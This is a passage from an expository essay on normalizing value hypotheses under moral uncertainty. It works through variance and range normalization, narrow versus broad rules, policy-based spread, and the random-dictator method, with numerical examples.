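With equal credences, the council's total scores have a correlation of 0.94 with each hypothesis, so in one sense the two hypotheses have equal influence. But most of that influence concerns a dump that nobody wants to build. Equalizing influence over the decisions that are actually open would require weighting each pair of options by how likely the choice between them is to be close, which depends on the other hypotheses and their credences.

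A defender can reply that measures of voting power leave out such facts by design. A constitution gives every citizen one vote regardless of opinion polls, and a citizen in a safe district has no complaint against the voting rule. This is a fair defence of variance normalization as an impartial procedure, but it does not show that hypotheses with equal credence will have equal influence on an agent who already knows a good deal about which options are bad.

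The theorem also concerns only the first tiny amount of credence. Once the council's credence in the hypothesis that favours the library exceeds 73%, that hypothesis always determines the disputed choice, and more credence has no further effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this to a voting bloc that has all the power without having all the votes.

### Can one be unfair to a theory?

Sepielli objected to Lockhart's version of equal treatment on the grounds that fairness is owed to people rather than to theories. Someone can be unfair to Kantians, but it is unclear what being unfair to Kantianism would mean; at most, she might have too little credence in it. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, an accurate representation of the theory should show this, even if a rival theory then determines the choice.

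MacAskill and colleagues accept this objection to any normalization that claims to describe how theories really compare. They reply that it has no force where there is no fact about how two theories compare, because then neither theory's stakes are really higher than the other's. The agent still has to act, and any scale she picks will favour some theories over others, so she has reason to pick one in an unbiased way. This reply covers only pairs of theories that lack a common unit, and MacAskill and colleagues' own later arguments suggest that there may be few such pairs.

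One of these arguments compares two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that also counts animals, at half the value of a human each. The options are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. It is natural to give them the values 0, 100 and 100 under the humans-only theory, and 0, 100 and 500 under the wider one, so that a human life is worth the same under both. If the options are equally probable, the standard deviations are 47 and 216. Variance normalization would therefore make a human life worth 4.6 times as much under the humans-only theory as under the wider one. Someone who came to care about animals would have to conclude that humans mattered less than she had thought.

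In another case, a man stops believing that art has value, then that other people's welfare does, and finally that his own happiness does. We would naturally say he believes that less and less is at stake. But if every hypothesis must have the same variance, each loss makes his remaining values more important, until he loses the last one and all value disappears at once.

The most general argument concerns theories that agree on every ratio of differences but differ in overall strength. Suppose someone who values her family above strangers becomes impartial. She may come to think that her family matters only as much as strangers always have, or that strangers matter as much as her family always has. Either change leads to a form of utilitarianism that ranks options and gambles the same way, but the stakes are higher throughout in the second. Variance normalization, like every rule based only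 on the statistics of a utility function, must give both the same scale. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it is not a mistake to believe in this difference, and they infer that no such rule can describe how theories really compare.

They then apply the idea to prioritarianism and utilitarianism, their original example of a pair without a common unit. An agent could divide her credence among many versions of prioritarianism that differ only in strength, giving very little to a version that values a year of healthy life a million times as much as utilitarianism does. She could then take a credence-weighted sum without using variance. But the result would depend heavily on her credence in the strongest versions. If she gives 99% of her prioritarian credence to a version of strength 1 and 1% to a version of strength 1,000, the average strength is about 11, and the 1% contributes 10 of that.

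This is another case of domination, which MacAskill and colleagues are prepared to accept when the stakes really differ. They compare it with Edward Teller's suggestion, before the first atomic test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, and nobody would have pretended that destroying the planet would be less bad. If the comparison with factual uncertainty holds, it also counts against using variance normalization to deliberately cap real differences in stakes, a use that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord leave open. The remaining defence of a cap is that maximizing expected value goes wrong whenever tiny probabilities are combined with enormous stakes, but that problem arises for uncertainty about facts too.

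### Honest and dishonest reports

When the utility functions belong to different people, each person may gain by misreporting. If a person's true utility function is u and she reports v, a wider gap between two options in v makes her report more likely to decide between them, and each such decision is worth the gap in u to her. By the voting-power calculation, her total benefit is proportional to the covariance of v and u, which is the average product of their deviations from their means.

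Suppose one person's true utilities for the landowner's four options are 2, 4, 4 and 10, as in the people column. Under range normalization, her honest report is 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, and its covariance with her true utilities is 1.125. If she reports 0, 0, 0 and 1 instead, the covariance rises to 1.25, so she gains by lying. In general, her best report under range normalization gives 1 to every option that is better than average for her and 0 to the rest. Variance normalization removes this advantage, because exaggerating increases the spread of her report and therefore the number it is divided by. The covariance is then 2.89 for the false report and 3 for the honest one. No report with the same variance can have a higher covariance with her true utilities than the honest one, so she does best by reporting honestly.

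This result holds only if she agrees with the reference distribution about which contests are likely to be close. If she is sure that the real contest is between housing and open woodland, she should put those two at opposite ends of her report and the other two in the middle. This widens the normalized gap between housing and woodland from 2 to 2.83 and gives her 41% more influence on that choice. The result also assumes, as the theorem does, that each person's influence is small.

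Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting methods, has objected that voters in real elections hold very different beliefs about the likely outcome, and that the strategic voting variance-style rules then encourage is especially harmful. This objection is reported second-hand, without the reasoning behind it. Strategic voting may do less harm under range normalization. If everyone votes strategically, range normalization becomes approval voting, in which each voter accepts or rejects each candidate, and which works fairly well. Resistance to strategy is only one virtue of a voting rule, and the quality of the resulting choices is what ultimately matters.

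None of this applies to a single person who is uncertain between theories. MacAskill and colleagues dismiss tactical voting in that setting because "Theories aren't agents". Someone who misstates the values of one of her own hypotheses deceives only herself. Honesty under variance normalization therefore supports using it between people, under restrictive conditions, but not between value hypotheses.

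### Hypotheses that already share a scale

An agent may have some hypotheses that share a unit and others that don't. Normalizing each one separately would lose the known exchange rates, as it does for the two versions of utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues describe a natural-seeming alternative, which is to add up the comparable hypotheses first, weighted by credence, and then normalize the sum against the rest. They reject it because the order of the steps changes the result in a perverse way.

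The following case is adapted from theirs. (In the original, the first hypothesis only ranks the options.) The second and third hypotheses share a unit, and the first is not comparable with either.

| Option | First hypothesis (credence 4/9) | Second hypothesis (credence 2/9) | Third hypothesis (credence 3/9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Averaging the comparable pair first gives A, B and C values of 8, 10 and 12, with a combined credence of 5/9. The two hypotheses nearly cancel out, so the standard deviation of their average is only 1.6, compared with 8.2 for the first hypothesis. Normalizing then scales up C's small remaining advantage until it is as large as A's advantage under the first hypothesis. Since 5/9 is more than 4/9, the agent chooses C. If she then rules out the second hypothesis, her credences in the first and third become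 4/7 and 3/7, and she switches to A, even though the hypothesis she ruled out ranks A best.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore tentatively recommend a single step. The agent divides all the comparable hypotheses by the same number, which preserves their shared unit, and chooses that number so that the spread of values on the group's scale equals the spread of each hypothesis outside the group. In the example, all three hypotheses have a standard deviation of 8.2, so no rescaling is necessary. A wins with a total of 13.3, against 10 for B and 6.7 for C. Without the second hypothesis the totals are 11.4, 10 and 8.6, so A still wins, but by a smaller margin, as one would expect.

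They describe the group's spread in words and a diagram, which leaves some details open. Pooling all the group's values into one distribution would not work in general, because adding a constant to one member's values would change the pooled variance, and such constants have no meaning if the hypotheses share only a unit. Averaging the members' variances, weighted by credence, avoids this. For the two versions of utilitarianism, with equal credence in each, the shared divisor would then be about 156. Under the humans-only theory, a world with 100 humans would be worth 0.64 more than an empty one, compared with 2.12 if that theory were normalized alone. The humans-only theory thus loses more than two thirds of its influence in a dispute with an unrelated hypothesis when it shares a scale with a higher-stakes theory.

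The same problem with order arises for uncertainty about facts, as Christian Tarsney pointed out to MacAskill and colleagues. Suppose the second and third columns of the table belong to a single theory, and the facts determine which column applies. If the agent averages over the facts first and then normalizes the average, the same reversal occurs. MacAskill and colleagues respond by first normalizing the values that a theory gives to outcomes, then taking expectations over theories and facts together. The agent must then use expected value throughout, so if she has credence in a theory that recommends always choosing the option with the best worst case, the method overrides that recommendation.

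## Measuring spread in one decision or across all of them

Anyone who uses variance normalization has to decide which options count towards the variance. A narrow rule, in terminology that comes from Sen, measures the spread of each hypothesis separately in every decision, using only the options available there, so the divisors change from one decision to the next. A broad rule measures the spread once, over all the decisions the agent might face, and keeps the same divisors throughout. The landowner's first calculation was narrow because it used only her own four options.

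The people who developed variance normalization disagree about which version is better. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer the broad one in their paper. MacAskill and colleagues, two of whom also wrote that paper, favor the narrow one in their book, though they say they are not confident.

### Recommendations in a circle

The main formal argument against narrow rules is a proof by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues that every such rule can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. The proof needs only three options and three hypotheses.

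| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that only A and B are available and that they have equal probabilities. Each hypothesis then has two values, and each of the six normalization rules divides by the gap between them or by half of it. After normalization the gap is the same size under every hypothesis, whether it started as 1 or 2. Only each hypothesis's ranking and credence then affect the choice, so the agent picks the option that hypotheses with more total credence rank higher.

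B is better than A under R and T, which have a combined credence of 0.7. C is better than B under R and S, which also have 0.7. But A is better than C under S and T, which have 0.6. The agent should therefore choose B over A, C over B, and A over C, which is Condorcet's voting paradox with credences in place of votes.

A broad rule avoids the cycle. If the three pairs are equally likely to come up, all three hypotheses have the same expected variance and need no rescaling. The credence-weighted totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so C beats both A and B. Choosing C over A gains 2 under R and loses 1 under each of S and T, for a credence-weighted gain of 0.8 and loss of 0.6. The narrow rule ranks A above C because it rescales all three gaps to the same size, even though the gap under R is twice as large as the others.

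Narrow rules also make the choice depend on options the agent doesn't take. With all three options available, narrow variance normalization recommends C, since the spreads are again equal. If B becomes unavailable, it recommends A. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their version has this defect, and think someone who found it serious enough could reasonably prefer a broad rule.

MacAskill and colleagues are less worried about exploitation. An agent with circular preferences might pay to swap A for B, pay again to swap B for C, and then swap C for a slightly worse version of A. They cite Arif Ahmed, who argues that agents whose preferences are circular only across different choice situations are not vulnerable to this. If he is right, such preferences are odd but may not leave the agent worse off.

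### Decisions with more at stake

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give more weight to another objection. Whether to tell a lie may matter much more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian, but narrow rules cannot represent this because they rescale both theories to the same spread in every decision.

Suppose that someone gives 60% credence to utilitarianism and 40% to a view that forbids lying. She expects two equally likely decisions. In one, she could lie to get a better table at a restaurant, which is worth 1 under utilitarianism. In the other, she could lie to a murderer to protect his intended victims, which is worth 1,000. Each lie is worth -10 under the other view. With two options and two hypotheses, a narrow rule always follows the hypothesis with more credence, so under that rule she should lie both times. If her credences were reversed, she should never lie, even to the murderer.

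A broad rule averages the variances across decisions. Under utilitarianism they are 0.25 and 250,000, so the average is about 125,000 and the divisor is its square root, 354. Under the prohibition both variances are 25, so the divisor is 5. After normalization and weighting by credence, lying about the table gains 0.002 and loses 0.8, while lying to the murderer gains 1.7 and loses 0.8. Under this rule, she should be honest at the restaurant and lie to the murderer.

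MacAskill and colleagues reply, as they do to the complaint about fairness, that without a common unit there is no fact about which hypothesis has more at stake. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because comparisons within a single hypothesis are meaningful without a common unit. Under utilitarianism, the murderer's visit has a thousand times as much at stake as the restaurant table, and a narrow rule ignores that ratio. MacAskill and colleagues themselves reject a voting rule based only on rankings for theories of this kind because it discards information about the size of differences.

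The loss can be serious. Suppose a council divides its credence equally among three hypotheses: that only jobs matter, that only wildlife matters, and that only heritage matters. It has to accept or refuse each of three projects, and the table gives the gain or loss from accepting each one.

| Project | Jobs | Wildlife | Heritage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Bypass | +1 | −3 | +1 |
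| Quarry | −3 | +1 | +1 |

Under a narrow rule, each project has two thirds of the credence in its favour, so the council accepts all three. If gains and losses add up across projects, accepting all three is worse by 1 under every hypothesis than refusing all three. A broad rule gives the hypotheses equal divisors and refuses each project. The example involves no circular preference, so Ahmed's argument doesn't help. Gustafsson similarly objects that variance normalization can prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse on every theory. A broad rule avoids this objection whenever its divisors stay fixed and values add up across decisions. *Accounting for Context* (2026) identifies a class of rules that adjust the weights of theories to the context and can therefore fail to respect a unanimous ranking.

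### What a broad rule has to know

The divisor that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose comes from the expected variance

V(u) = Σ P(D)·Var_D(u),

where D is a set of options that the agent might face together, P(D) is the probability of facing it, and Var_D(u) is the variance of u within it. They prefer this to Sepielli's suggestion of a single variance over all conceivable options. On many moral views, the value of an option depends on what else is available. Saving one person may be admirable if the alternative is to save nobody, and wrong if one could have saved two at the same cost. Such an option has no single value to enter into the overall variance.

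*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies variance voting to an agent that acts over many steps, and notes that earlier work had not settled what the variance should be taken over. It uses the expected variance across time steps, a broad rule that treats each step as a decision.

The usual objection to broad rules is that nobody can compute them. MacAskill and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for preferring narrow rules. (The other is that when some options cannot be compared at all under a theory, they think narrow rules stop the problem from spreading to the agent's whole ranking.) Using a broad rule requires knowing at least roughly where an option falls among all possible options, and they doubt anyone could know this. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede the difficulty but reply that they are giving a criterion for what is correct, and that which procedure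 people should follow in practice is a separate question.

That reply would be weak if the criterion gave no guidance at all, but with two hypotheses a broad rule requires only the ratio of their divisors, and often a rough estimate is enough. The landowner, for instance, needs to know only whether the wildlife divisor is more than about 2.2 times the people divisor.

Narrow rules are also harder to apply than they look, because the agent has to decide what counts as one option. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options, A to D, whose values are 18, 16, 6 and 0 under one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 under another. Both theories have a variance of 54. If there are two morally equivalent ways of doing D, counting them separately raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory, which ranks D highest, loses weight relative to the first. An agent with 39% credence in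 the first theory should choose D before the split and A after it.

Their solution is to weight each option by how much of the space of possibilities it takes up. The two versions of D then split D's weight between them, and the variances stay at 54. This works, but a narrow rule then needs a reference distribution too. Exact duplicates are easy to merge, but real options usually differ a little, and then someone using a narrow rule must also judge how much of the space each one occupies.

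### The prior and what happens after learning

The obvious source for the probabilities P(D) is the agent's current credences. But these change as she learns and acts, so the divisors would change too.

Suppose the landowner starts with equal probabilities and so prefers housing to open woodland. Suppose also that building houses would make her a property developer, and that developers meet options in the proportions of her district's records, which favour woodland. Once she had built, she would rank woodland above housing. If she used her current credences, she would therefore build even though she could foresee wishing she hadn't, and without expecting to learn anything new about the valley or about which hypothesis is right.

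Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard this kind of foreseeable regret as a serious problem for using updated probabilities, though they say their other arguments would still work with those probabilities. They propose using the agent's fundamental prior instead, meaning her credences before she takes any evidence into account. Bayesians, who model beliefs as probabilities updated on evidence, disagree about whether such a prior is simply a psychological fact about a person or is constrained by reason. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take no side and assume only that the agent has one.

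When the utility functions belong to different people, everyone would need to share the same prior. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that this adds no new difficulty, because adding up people's preferences already requires a common set of probabilities. They cite the philosopher John Broome's result that if coherent people disagree about probabilities, a group's preferences cannot both be coherent and respect unanimous agreement.

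A fixed prior removes the regret that comes from shifting divisors, but nobody can observe the credences she had before all evidence. Two people who now agree about every fact and every moral theory could have different divisors, and so be required to act differently, because their priors differed. An agent also can't correct her prior if it turns out to have been badly wrong about the options she would face.

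### The size of the universe

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on LessWrong, gave an example of this in a comment on Armstrong's post about the random-dictator method. The amount at stake under total utilitarianism depends on how many lives the universe can support. Suppose an agent normalizes total utilitarianism while unsure of the universe's size, and later learns the size or gets evidence about it. She will then put almost all her effort into total utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be bigger than she expected, and almost none if it turns out to be smaller.

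The same thing happens under a broad variance rule. Suppose total utilitarianism has a standard deviation of 1 in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one, while a rival hypothesis has a standard deviation of 1 in both. If p is the prior probability that the universe is large, the divisor for total utilitarianism is √(p·1,000² + (1 − p)·1²). Suppose also that the agent learns the universe's size and then faces a dispute in which each side's stake equals its standard deviation in that universe. The last two columns of the table below give the credence that total utilitarianism needs to prevail.

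| Prior chance of a large universe | Divisor | Credence needed if large | Credence needed if small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 707 | 41% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 91% |

If the agent had known the universe's size when she normalized, the figure would be 50% in every case. The table supports the second half of Dai's claim more fully than the first. Total utilitarianism loses nearly all its influence in a small universe, even when a large one had seemed very unlikely. But it takes over in a large universe only if the agent had thought one unlikely, because its weight can grow by at most a factor of 1/√p.

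The objection grew out of a deal that Dai imagined in a 2014 post, *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*. Tom is a total utilitarian, and Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to support 10¹²⁰ computing operations or 3^^^3, a number far too long to write out. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the figure is 10¹²⁰, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is 3^^^3. Tom accepts these lopsided terms because extra resources would be worth much more to him in the larger universe.

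Dai then applies the same deal to the moral theories that one person finds plausible. In the moral parliament that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed, each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate. Those who care about enormous futures would have traded away their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Current physics suggests that our universe allows only about 10¹²⁰ operations, which would make it a small one, so delegates who care little about the far future would now control the parliament.

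This can be read as a defence of fixed divisors. Tom and Eve both gain by their own standards at the time of the deal, and a fixed divisor likewise gives each hypothesis the most influence where it has the most at stake. One commenter on the post thought the shift reasonable without any deal, since a philanthropist who learns that the universe is small should give less to long-term causes, which are now worth less. Dai became more sceptical of the parliament, but pointed out that forbidding trades also has a drawback, since the agent may then choose one option over another even though none of her theories considers it better. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai restated the argument for acting as if the deal had been made, and allowed that a total utilitarian might not accept it.

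It remains hard to accept that a possibility the agent has ruled out affects how much a theory counts. In the first row of the table, total utilitarianism counts about 700 times less in the small universe than it would have if she had never considered a large one, and nothing about her actual circumstances explains the difference.

Another commenter on Dai's post noted that the parliament faces the same choice between narrow and broad decisions. If the delegates decide only what to do next, they miss trades over time that would be better according to every theory. If they settle everything in advance, the scheme is much harder to apply and has no obvious way to handle changes in the agent's moral credences, unless the plan includes a branch for each possible change. The commenter guessed that settling everything in advance was still better.

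Armstrong responded to Dai by suggesting a separate normalization for each possible size. Let X be whatever the agent is uncertain about. Each utility function gets a divisor for every value x, equal to the gap between the best policy and the random dictator when X = x, instead of one divisor averaged over all values of X. Learning the size then doesn't change the balance between hypotheses.

Armstrong saw that this distorts the utility functions, because dividing by a different number in each case changes their expected values. Total utilitarianism gets less weight in large universes and more in small ones, the reverse of what the theory implies. With the figures above, a life in the large universe would count a thousandth as much as a life in the small one. Suppose the two sizes are equally likely, and the agent can fund either a project that saves one life if the universe is small or one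 that saves 100 lives if it is large. A total utilitarian should choose the second, with an expected 50 lives against 0.5. After separate normalization the second project scores 0.05 and the first still scores 0.5, so the agent would fund the first even if she were certain of total utilitarianism. Armstrong asked whether there was an obvious improvement but did not offer one. His suggestion to normalize separately is in effect a narrow rule that treats possible states of the world as separate decisions, and it loses information about stakes as other narrow rules do.

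### When the variance is infinite

A broad rule also requires the variance to exist. According to MacAskill and colleagues, one advantage of variance normalization over range normalization is that it can handle many theories with no best or worst outcome. Under total utilitarianism, for example, adding another happy person always improves a world, so the range is infinite. The variance can still be finite if extreme values become improbable quickly enough.

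Finite variance is a demanding condition. Suppose the value 2ᵏ has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so that 2 has probability 1/2, 4 has probability 1/4, and so on. Each value's square times its probability is 2ᵏ, so each value adds twice as much to the average square as the one before. With values up to k = 10, the mean is 10, the average square is 2,046, and the standard deviation is about 44. Including values up to k = 20 raises the standard deviation to about 1,448. The added outcomes have a combined probability of less than one in a thousand, but because the standard deviation is the divisor, they reduce the hypothesis's weight in every decision by a factor of 33. With no cut-off, the variance is infinite and the hypothesis has no influence.

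When values double at each step, the variance is finite only if the probability falls by more than a factor of four per step. The mean absolute deviation from the median is finite if the probability falls by more than a factor of two. For example, if the value 2ᵏ has probability 2/3ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on, the median is 2, the mean is 4, and the mean absolute deviation is 2, but the variance is infinite. The voting-power argument justified squaring the deviations, but squaring rules out some hypotheses that the mean absolute deviation can handle.

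Averaging over decisions can cause the same trouble even when each decision is unproblematic on its own. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues construct a prior under which the average influence of a small rise in credence is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Their theorem excludes such priors by assumption. Narrow rules have an advantage here, since a decision with finitely many options has a finite variance whenever every option has a finite expected value.

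One could avoid infinite variance by holding that utility is bounded. One commenter on Dai's post argued that a bound also solves other puzzles about tiny probabilities of enormous value, while another called it as artificial as supposing that the real numbers stop somewhere. Even if there is a bound, its position matters as much as the cut-off did. If every value above 2¹⁰ counts as 2¹⁰, the standard deviation in the example is about 54, and if the bound is 2²⁰, it is about 1,770. To work out how much a theory should count in an ordinary decision, the agent would have to know where its bound lies, among outcomes that she will almost certainly never face.

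## Measuring spread over policies

A broad rule needs a probability for every decision the agent might face. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* avoids this by treating the agent's whole future as a single choice among policies. Each policy has an expected utility under each value hypothesis, and a hypothesis's spread is the spread of these expected utilities under a reference distribution over policies.

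Suppose a town will have either a flood or a drought next year, with equal probability. In a flood the council can open a sluice gate or leave it shut, and in a drought it can ration water or not. A policy specifies what the council would do in each case, so there are four policies. Under the flood hypothesis, opening the gate has value 1, leaving it shut has value 0, and rationing makes no difference. Under the drought hypothesis, rationing has value 1, not rationing has value 0, and the gate makes no difference.

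| Policy | Flood hypothesis | Drought hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gate, ration | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open the gate, don't ration | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leave it shut, ration | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leave it shut, don't ration | 0 | 0 |

The best value is 0.5 because each event has only an even chance of happening. If the four policies are equally probable, both hypotheses have a standard deviation of 0.25.

Armstrong measures spread over policies because policies are what the agent controls. Anything outside its control doesn't affect the spread. If the flood hypothesis also gave the value 1,000 to having a drought instead of a flood, every policy's expected utility would rise by 500. The standard deviation over policies would still be 0.25, while the standard deviation over outcomes would be about 500. A commenter on a companion post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, worried that someone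 could rig the result against a hypothesis by adding impossible outcomes that it rates as extremely good or bad. No policy leads to those outcomes, so they can't inflate the hypothesis's spread.

However, the set of policies depends on when the agent draws it up. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, a decision worth 1 is at stake tomorrow and all later decisions are worth only a millionth. If the agent normalizes today, the later decisions hardly count. If it normalizes the day after tomorrow, only those decisions remain, and every rule scales them up about a million times more than it would today. The agent therefore has to fix the set of policies at one starting time, just as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord have to fix a prior.

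Measuring spread also requires weighting the policies. Armstrong allows any distribution and mentions two. The first gives every policy the same probability, which is possible if there are finitely many. The second depends on a policy's complexity, and the usual version halves the probability for every extra bit in the policy's shortest description. "Always ration" then gets far more weight than rationing on a scattered list of dates.

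### Duplicate policies

Suppose the landowner from the earlier example must hire one of ten firms to build the golf course or the housing, and each of her hypotheses assigns the same value whichever firm she hires. Counting each combination separately, she has 22 plans: ten for housing, ten for the golf course, and one each for the reserve and the woodland. If the plans are equally probable, the people hypothesis has a standard deviation of 3.10 and the wildlife hypothesis 5.75, compared with 3 and 10 before. The wildlife divisor is now only 1.9 times the people divisor, which is below the critical ratio of about 2.2, so she should choose open woodland, whereas with a single firm she should have built houses.

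Every rule except range can change in this way, because duplicates shift the mean, the median and all the averages built on them, but can't move the best or worst value. The companion post calls this insensitivity to duplicates cloning indifference.

One way to avoid the problem is to take the definition of a policy literally. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation, including those her earlier choices rule out, so it must include a choice of firm even if the landowner leaves the valley alone. That makes 40 policies, ten for each use of the valley, and the standard deviations return to 3 and 10. But this works only if hiring the firm is a separate, later decision. If she picks the use and the firm together from a list of 22, the duplicates cause the same problem again, although nothing of substance has changed.

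Weighting by simplicity works in both cases. Naming one of ten firms takes about 3.3 extra bits, which divides a plan's probability by ten, so the ten housing plans together get about as much weight as the original plan. The companion post rules this out with a symmetry axiom, under which the labels of policies and the details of their implementation make no difference.

### Circumstances divided into irrelevant cases

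The other failure affects variance in particular. Suppose the agent will find itself in one of several worlds, learns which one before it acts, and chooses separately in each. The expected utility of a policy is then the sum of p·u(a) over the worlds, where p is a world's probability and u(a) is the value of the action the policy prescribes there. If all policies are equally probable, the choices in different worlds are independent, and the variances of independent quantities add. Multiplying a quantity by p multiplies its variance by p². So

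Var(u) = Σ p²·Var_w(u),

where Var_w(u) is the variance of u over the actions available in world w. The range, by contrast, is the sum of p times the range in each world, and the same goes for max-mean and mean-min.

Now suppose the water company announces a drought in a bulletin with a random number from 1 to 100. The number makes no difference to value under any hypothesis, but the council will see it, so a policy can prescribe rationing for some numbers and not for others. The drought is now split into 100 worlds, each with probability 1/200. The variance of the drought hypothesis within each world is 1/4, as before. Its total variance is 100 × (1/200)² × 1/4 = 1/1,600, which gives a standard deviation of 0.025, a tenth of its previous value. The flood hypothesis still has a standard deviation of 0.25, so variance normalization now gives the drought hypothesis ten times as much weight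 as the flood hypothesis.

| Rule | Flood divisor | Drought divisor with 100 bulletins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean-min | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.025 | 10 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.25 | 0.028 | 8.9 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.25 | 0.020 | 12.6 |

The spread shrinks because a random policy decides separately for each bulletin number. Nearly every policy rations for about half of the numbers, so its expected utility is about 0.25. Policies that always or never ration still exist, so the range stays the same, but they are only two of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to respond to a drought.

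The weights affect decisions when the hypotheses favor different uses of the same resource. Suppose the council also has a small grant to spend on flood equipment or drought equipment, worth 0.005 under whichever hypothesis it serves. Under range normalization, the council should buy the equipment favored by the hypothesis in which it has more credence. Under variance normalization, it should buy drought equipment unless its credence in the flood hypothesis is above about 91%. This difference arises only because someone numbered the bulletins.

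Armstrong calls this a big worry. Agents constantly observe details that are irrelevant to every hypothesis, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal or a slight difference in the light from a distant star. To apply the rule, an agent would have to decide how finely to list these details, and a finer list favours hypotheses about the circumstances with the most detail. If the drought were the only event in question, subdividing it would do no harm, because every hypothesis's standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The mean absolute difference fails even then, because how much it shrinks depends on the shape of the hypothesis. If half the actions are approved under one hypothesis and a tenth under another, splitting their only circumstance in two lowers the first hypothesis's mean absolute difference by 25% and the second's by 9%.

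Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' broad rule also uses variance but avoids this problem. It averages the variances of separate decisions, so each probability enters unsquared. The drought contributes 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 before the subdivision and 100 × 1/200 × 1/4 = 1/8 after it. The failure comes from combining variance with equally weighted policies. A commenter on the companion post objected to the symmetry axiom on related grounds. A policy consists of choices for different circumstances, and the commenter saw no reason why a rule should ignore shuffling the labels of whole policies, which destroys that structure.

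Simplicity weights also reduce the distortion from numbering the bulletins. Suppose the two simple responses to a drought, always rationing and never rationing, share half the probability, and all 2¹⁰⁰ responses share the other half equally. The drought hypothesis's standard deviation is then 0.18, so the numbering raises its weight by a factor of 1.4 instead of 10.

### The random dictator

The random dictator from *Best utility normalisation method to date* can also be written as a formula over policies. Let π*ᵢ be the best policy under hypothesis i, and let π_rd be the lottery that follows π*ᵢ with a probability equal to the credence cᵢ. Each utility function becomes

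Ûᵢ = Uᵢ / (E[Uᵢ | π*ᵢ] − E[Uᵢ | π_rd]),

and the agent maximizes the sum of cᵢ·Ûᵢ. The divisor is the hypothesis's average shortfall under the lottery.

This fixes both failures. Adding a copy of a policy changes neither the best value nor the lottery. Subdividing a drought doesn't matter either, because the drought hypothesis's best policy rations regardless of the bulletin number, and the divisor contains only expected values.

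The lottery only sets the scale, which answers an objection from voting theory. A commenter pointed out that a random dictator never chooses an option that is everybody's second choice. Armstrong replied with a case of n equally credible hypotheses. Each assigns 1 to its own favourite option, 1/2 to a shared second choice, and 0 to everything else. All the divisors are equal, so a favourite scores 1 in total and the shared option scores n/2. With three or more hypotheses, the agent chooses the shared option.

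Ties are a harder problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, note that the lottery is well defined only if, whenever a theory has several top-ranked options, every other theory is indifferent between them. In the town, the flood hypothesis is indifferent about rationing, so it has many best policies. If the lottery breaks this tie at random, both hypotheses have a shortfall of 0.125 and equal weight, however many bulletins there are. If it breaks ties in favour of the other hypothesis, the two hypotheses share a best policy, so both shortfalls are zero and the formula divides by zero. Armstrong interprets a zero shortfall as giving that hypothesis strict priority, so the agent considers only the policies that are best under it and uses the other hypotheses to choose among them.

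The method's double counting of credence can change which option wins when a compromise is available. Suppose a hypothesis with 60% credence assigns 1 to its favourite option, 0.5 to a compromise and 0 to its rival's favourite, while the rival, with 40% credence, assigns them 0, 0.9 and 1. If the utilities are weighted by credence alone, the compromise beats the first hypothesis's favourite by 0.66 to 0.6. If they are also divided by the shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.6, the compromise loses by 1.35 to 1.5.

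Armstrong finds the same effect in groups of similar hypotheses. If nine of ten equally credible hypotheses largely agree, the lottery nearly always picks a policy that suits them, and together they outweigh the tenth by about 81 to 1. Taking square roots of the credences doesn't fix this. A single 90% hypothesis would then outweigh a 10% one by 9 to 1, but nine nearly identical hypotheses sharing the 90% would still outweigh it by 81 to 1. The ratio would therefore change abruptly if the nine became exactly alike and the agent counted them as one.

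A comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* had already suggested using the same lottery as the reference distribution for variance. With two hypotheses, this removes the double counting. Let g₁ again be the loss, under the first hypothesis, from following the second one's best policy, and let g₂ be the reverse. The standard deviations over the lottery are √(c₁c₂)·g₁ for the first hypothesis and √(c₁c₂)·g₂ for the second. The shared factor √(c₁c₂) cancels, so each hypothesis keeps its ordinary credence. The nine similar hypotheses likewise outweigh the tenth by 9 to 1. The correction isn't exact in general. If three hypotheses have nothing in common and have credences of 80%, 10% and 10%, the largest outweighs each of the others by 6 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, compared with 36 to 1 when dividing by the shortfall. Random tie-breaking also brings back some of the subdivision problem, though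 the numbered bulletins would raise the drought hypothesis's weight by a factor of 1.7 instead of 10.

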